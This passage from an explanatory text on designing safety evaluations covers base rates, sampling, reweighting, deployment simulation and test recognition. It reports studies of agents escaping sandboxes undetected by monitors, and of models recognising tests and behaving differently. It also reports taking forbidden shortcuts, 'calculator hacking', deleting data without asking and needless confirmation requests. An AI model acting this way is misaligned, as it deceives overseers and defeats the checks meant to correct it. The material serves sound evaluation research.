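The best share of dangerous cases depends on the test set's purpose. A sample of real traffic that is small enough to label usually contains too few dangerous cases to measure misses.

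### Copying the real mix

A random sample of real traffic needs the fewest assumptions. The share of alarms in the sample that are correct estimates precision in use, and the number of alarms shows how much work reviewers would have. Its harmless cases are also as varied as those real users produce.

When dangerous cases are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them to measure the miss rate. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous. A random sample of 10,000 contains one dangerous case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains exactly one, the measured miss rate will be either 0% or 100%. The same sample would measure Model B's false-alarm rate of 4% to within about 0.4 percentage points.

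People would have to label about a million cases to find 100 dangerous ones. At a minute per case, that would take one person eight years of full-time work, and the margin of error on Model B's 20% miss rate would still be about 8 percentage points.

False alarms take much less work to measure than misses, since reviewers only need to check the cases the system stops. But showing that a false-alarm rate is very low takes a large sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A system that raises no false alarms in 3,000 harmless cases therefore has a false-alarm rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

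A false-alarm rate of 0.1% may not be low enough. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a hit rate of 90%, it means about 1,000 false alarms for every 90 hits. To be confident that at least half the alarms are right, the evaluator would need to see no false alarms in about 33,000 harmless cases, or only one in about 53,000.

### Equal numbers of each

The best argument for equal numbers is statistical. If a result depends on both error rates, and every case costs the same to collect and label, the best split is

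dangerous cases : harmless cases = a√(H(1 − H)) : b√(FA(1 − FA))

H and FA are the hit and false-alarm rates, and a and b are how much the result changes when each of them changes slightly. For Model B, the best split depends heavily on the question:

| What the evaluator wants to estimate | Best share of dangerous cases |
|---|---|
| *d'* | 39% |
| Precision when danger is rare | 9% |
| Expected cost, if 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms | 67% |

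Precision needs mostly harmless cases because, when danger is rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate changes precision a lot.

An equal split is a good compromise if the test set has to estimate several measures. By this formula, its margin of error is never more than 41% wider than the best split's. For Model B, it is 29% wider for precision and at most 6% wider for the other two measures. A test set that copied a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 would give a margin for *d'* about 39 times as wide as the best split's.

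Precision measured on a balanced set doesn't carry over to real use, but the two error rates do if the cases resemble real ones.

### Loading the set and reweighting

An evaluator may want many borderline cases, since good systems seldom differ on easy ones. The evaluator can then reweight the results so that each kind of case counts as much as it would in real use.

Model A refuses 38% of hard negatives and 2% of ordinary harmless requests, so its false-alarm rate is 20% on a test with equal numbers of the two. If only 1% of real harmless requests are hard negatives, its false-alarm rate in use is 0.01 × 38% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.4%. If 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous, its precision would then be 3.9%, compared with 0.5% at the 20% false-alarm rate.

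Evaluators can also use reweighting when they search real traffic for dangerous cases. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the traffic into groups, sample the suspicious groups more heavily, and weight each sampled case by the number of real cases it represents.

Suppose a million agent actions include 100 dangerous ones. A crude filter marks 10,000 actions, such as deletions and payments, as suspicious, including 80 of the dangerous ones. Reviewers label 2,000 suspicious actions, each representing five, and 2,000 of the others, each representing 495. They can expect to find 16 dangerous actions among the suspicious ones they label, which gives an estimate of 80 for the whole suspicious group. A simple random sample of 4,000 actions would contain no dangerous ones about two-thirds of the time.

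The reviewers have only a 4% chance of finding any of the other 20 dangerous actions. If they find one, it counts as 495, and the estimate jumps from 80 to 575. The method is right on average, but in most samples the estimate is too low. If the reviewers find none in 2,000, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of almost 1,500 dangerous actions in the unsuspicious group.

When reviewers miss dangerous actions, a detector's hit rate can also look too high. If a test set contains 20 dangerous actions but reviewers find only 16, a detector that catches 14 of those 16 seems to have a hit rate of 88%. If it catches none of the 4 that looked harmless, its true hit rate is 70%.

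Exact reweighting requires knowing each case's probability of being sampled. OpenAI built a set of challenging prompts around real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. Since OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, nobody can say how many real conversations each one represents.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve relating three earlier OpenAI models' scores on these prompts to their rates in real use, then used it to predict the rates for GPT-5.4. The curve predicted that 0.7 replies per 100,000 would help with non-violent crime, but the observed figure was 11.4. The prompts can also fail to show that a problem has grown. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremist content in real ChatGPT use rose from 0.8 to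 4.6 replies per 100,000, but neither model gave an unsafe response to the challenging prompts on extremism.

### What reweighting assumes

Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision at a 2% attack rate by assuming that a change in prevalence leaves the detector's scores within each class unchanged. The dangerous test cases must therefore resemble dangerous cases in use, and the harmless ones must resemble real harmless cases, or the evaluator will reweight the wrong error rates.

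Synthetic attacks often break this assumption. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks fixed and found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how far they had optimised the attacks. Changing the prevalence cannot correct for this variation in the miss rate.

The false-alarm rate looks too low if the harmless cases are easy and too high if too many of them are hard negatives. Using real harmless traffic avoids both problems.

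Adaptive attackers are harder to allow for, because they change which dangerous cases occur. Suppose a filter misses 10% of blunt requests and 90% of disguised ones. If 90% of the dangerous test requests are blunt, the measured miss rate is 18%. Once attackers learn what works and disguise 90% of their requests, the miss rate is 82%. Prevalence may rise too. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, and only one tested attackers who adapt.

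The dangerous cases may change even without a human attacker, because newer agents can be better at avoiding detection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in simulated sandboxes, which are restricted environments that an agent should not leave, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A test set made from earlier models' attempts could therefore make the monitor look much better at catching newer models than it is.

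The 45% also depends on the choice of cases. It excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The 45% is more useful for judging the monitor, and the 16% for judging the model and monitor together. Neither figure shows how often undetected escapes would happen in ordinary use, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

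### Reporting a range of prevalences

If the prevalence of dangerous cases is unknown, an evaluator can show what the same error rates would mean at several possible values. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose this in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* for tools that detect impersonation on calls, such as when a criminal imitates an executive's face and voice to persuade an employee to transfer money. They count a hit only if the defence stops the transfer, because a warning afterwards is too late to prevent it.

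They illustrate the proposal with 100,000 hypothetical interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks:

| Prevalence | False-alarm rate | Attacks | Attacks prevented | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

When attacks become ten times rarer, precision stays about the same only if the false-alarm rate also falls to a tenth. A bank that knows roughly how often criminals target its staff can use the row closest to that rate. The table requires no extra testing, since anyone can calculate it from the two error rates.

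However, a buyer who learns only that precision is between 1% and 48% still doesn't know whether staff will trust the alarms. The table also presents the error rates as exact. If the 1% false alarm rate came from 10 false alarms in 1,000 harmless calls, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Precision at a prevalence of 0.1% would then be between 5% and 14%, so a careful report would give an interval in each row.

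Ho and colleagues suggest reporting results separately for different requested actions, and perhaps checking only the risky ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 interactions involve a payment, and these include 80 of the 100 attacks. A defence that checked only these would prevent 72 attacks and raise about 9 false alarms, so its precision would be 89%. It would prevent 18 fewer attacks than a defence that checked everything, but would interrupt about 990 fewer harmless interactions.

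### How common dangerous cases are

Few estimates of prevalence have been published, and most measure something slightly different. The closest figure for agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

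The share of irreversible actions differs from the share of dangerous ones. Most emails to customers are presumably what the user wanted, even though they can't be undone, while a reversible action can still be dangerous if it exposes private data. Claude also classified the actions, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data because of its privacy rules. The share is so small that even a false-alarm rate of a few tenths of a percent would account for much of it.

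Real traffic can also contain tests. Some of the riskiest groups of actions involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. An evaluator who matched the mix of cases in that traffic would partly be copying other people's test sets.

Using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, Yu and colleagues estimate that 5 in every 10,000 queries concern self-harm and 14 concern hate or toxicity. WildChat's users agreed to publish their chats in return for free access, which may have discouraged some dangerous requests.

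Williams and colleagues measured how often models misbehave in real use. GPT-5.4, for example, gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. This rate is roughly the prevalence of dangerous requests multiplied by the miss rate, so it sets a lower limit on prevalence, but neither number can be calculated from it alone. The rate would halve if a developer halved the model's miss rate, or if dangerous requests became half as common.

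Prevalence also depends on whether a case is an action, a session or a user. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous and sessions have 100 actions, about 1% of sessions contain a dangerous action, assuming these actions occur independently. Among users with 50 sessions each, about 39% encounter at least one. But dangerous actions may come in clusters. If each affected session contains 20 of them, only 1 session in 2,000 is affected.

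False-alarm rates, too, depend on whether they are measured per action or per session. Combining auto mode's rate of 0.4% per action with the share of *sessions* that are dangerous would make precision look far too high. Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of tool calls, so agents that make hundreds of calls per task affect it more than agents that make a few.

### Replaying real traffic

OpenAI has developed a way to test a new model on the real mix of cases before releasing it. In *deployment simulation*, researchers take a conversation that a user had with an earlier model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader labels the reply. The share of replies labeled bad is a forecast of the rate of bad replies after release, which researchers can later check against real use.

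Williams and colleagues made such forecasts for three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, and forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because fabricated facts are always far more common than misbehaviour such as extremist content. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same.

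The simulation was more useful when the real rate of disallowed content changed substantially. Among the kinds of content whose rate had changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. Large changes are probably the better test of the method, since a developer who expects no change has little need for a forecast.

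Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while appearing to search for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

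One of the 20 categories, asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, resembles a false alarm. Williams and colleagues predicted 22.6 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The observed rate was 17.6, down from 45.0 for GPT-5.2. The same method could forecast ordinary over-refusal, which is not among the categories.

A simulation shares the main weakness of random sampling, which is that it can miss rare problems. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and assumed that their audit would notice any new problem that appeared at least ten times. They could be confident of seeing ten cases only if the problem was common enough to produce about 20 on average, or roughly 3 per 100,000 conversations. A sample of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest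 stratified sampling as a remedy, but point out that old conversations may never trigger a danger that arises from a new model's abilities.

OpenAI used the method on coding agents before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). Allowing for chance, Astra's true rate could be about 30% to 70% lower than Sol's.

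These counts include the monitor's own false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 0.06% would produce nearly all of Astra's 34 flags. If the monitor raised the same number of false alarms for both models, the real improvement would be larger than the 53% drop in flags. Labelling the 107 flagged tasks by hand would take little work and would show how many are false alarms.

### Tests that models recognise

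A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and many tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. With tests as the signal, these rates give a *d'* of at least 3.9. The clues mentioned in its reasoning were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

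Replayed traffic is more convincing, but a model may still detect signs of a test. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Excluding the tasks where either model seemed to detect a test hardly changed the comparison, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

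More models seem to be recognizing when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but objects that this does not show whether the choices became safer or by how much.

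AISI treats the problem as part of a wider decline in how well people can oversee models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) finds that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

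A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which models were told that their environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 barely changed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right objective or a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

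Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests when it classifies them as tests and 70% when it doesn't. If it classifies 99% of test requests and 5% of real ones as tests, its hit rate will be about 95% in the evaluation and 71% in real use. If the harmless test cases come from real traffic and give a false-alarm rate of 4%, the measured *d'* will be about 3.4, while the *d'* in real use will be about 2.3. Making only the harmless cases realistic would therefore leave a large error.

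A realistic *share* of dangerous cases may also help, though this is less obvious. A model that starts each case in a fresh conversation can't see how many of the others are dangerous, unlike human reviewers, who remember earlier cases and adjust to them. But a model may have learned that dangerous situations are usually tests. Suppose developers run one test session for every 1,000 real ones, and an easy chance to steal a password occurs in half the test sessions but only 1 in 10,000 real ones. A model that assumed it was in a test whenever it found such a chance would be right 83% of the time, however realistic the details. If only 1% of test sessions contained the chance, the figure would fall to 9%.

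A test set would need many more harmless sessions to achieve that, but replayed traffic can easily supply them. One way to create the dangerous cases is to insert a dangerous action into the record of a real session, as Apollo Research did when it tested auto mode. Most of the session is then realistic, although the inserted part may still show that the session was altered. Griffin and colleagues found such signs in their own attacks, where an agent's reasoning sometimes mentioned a "side task" that did not appear in the instructions shown to the monitor.
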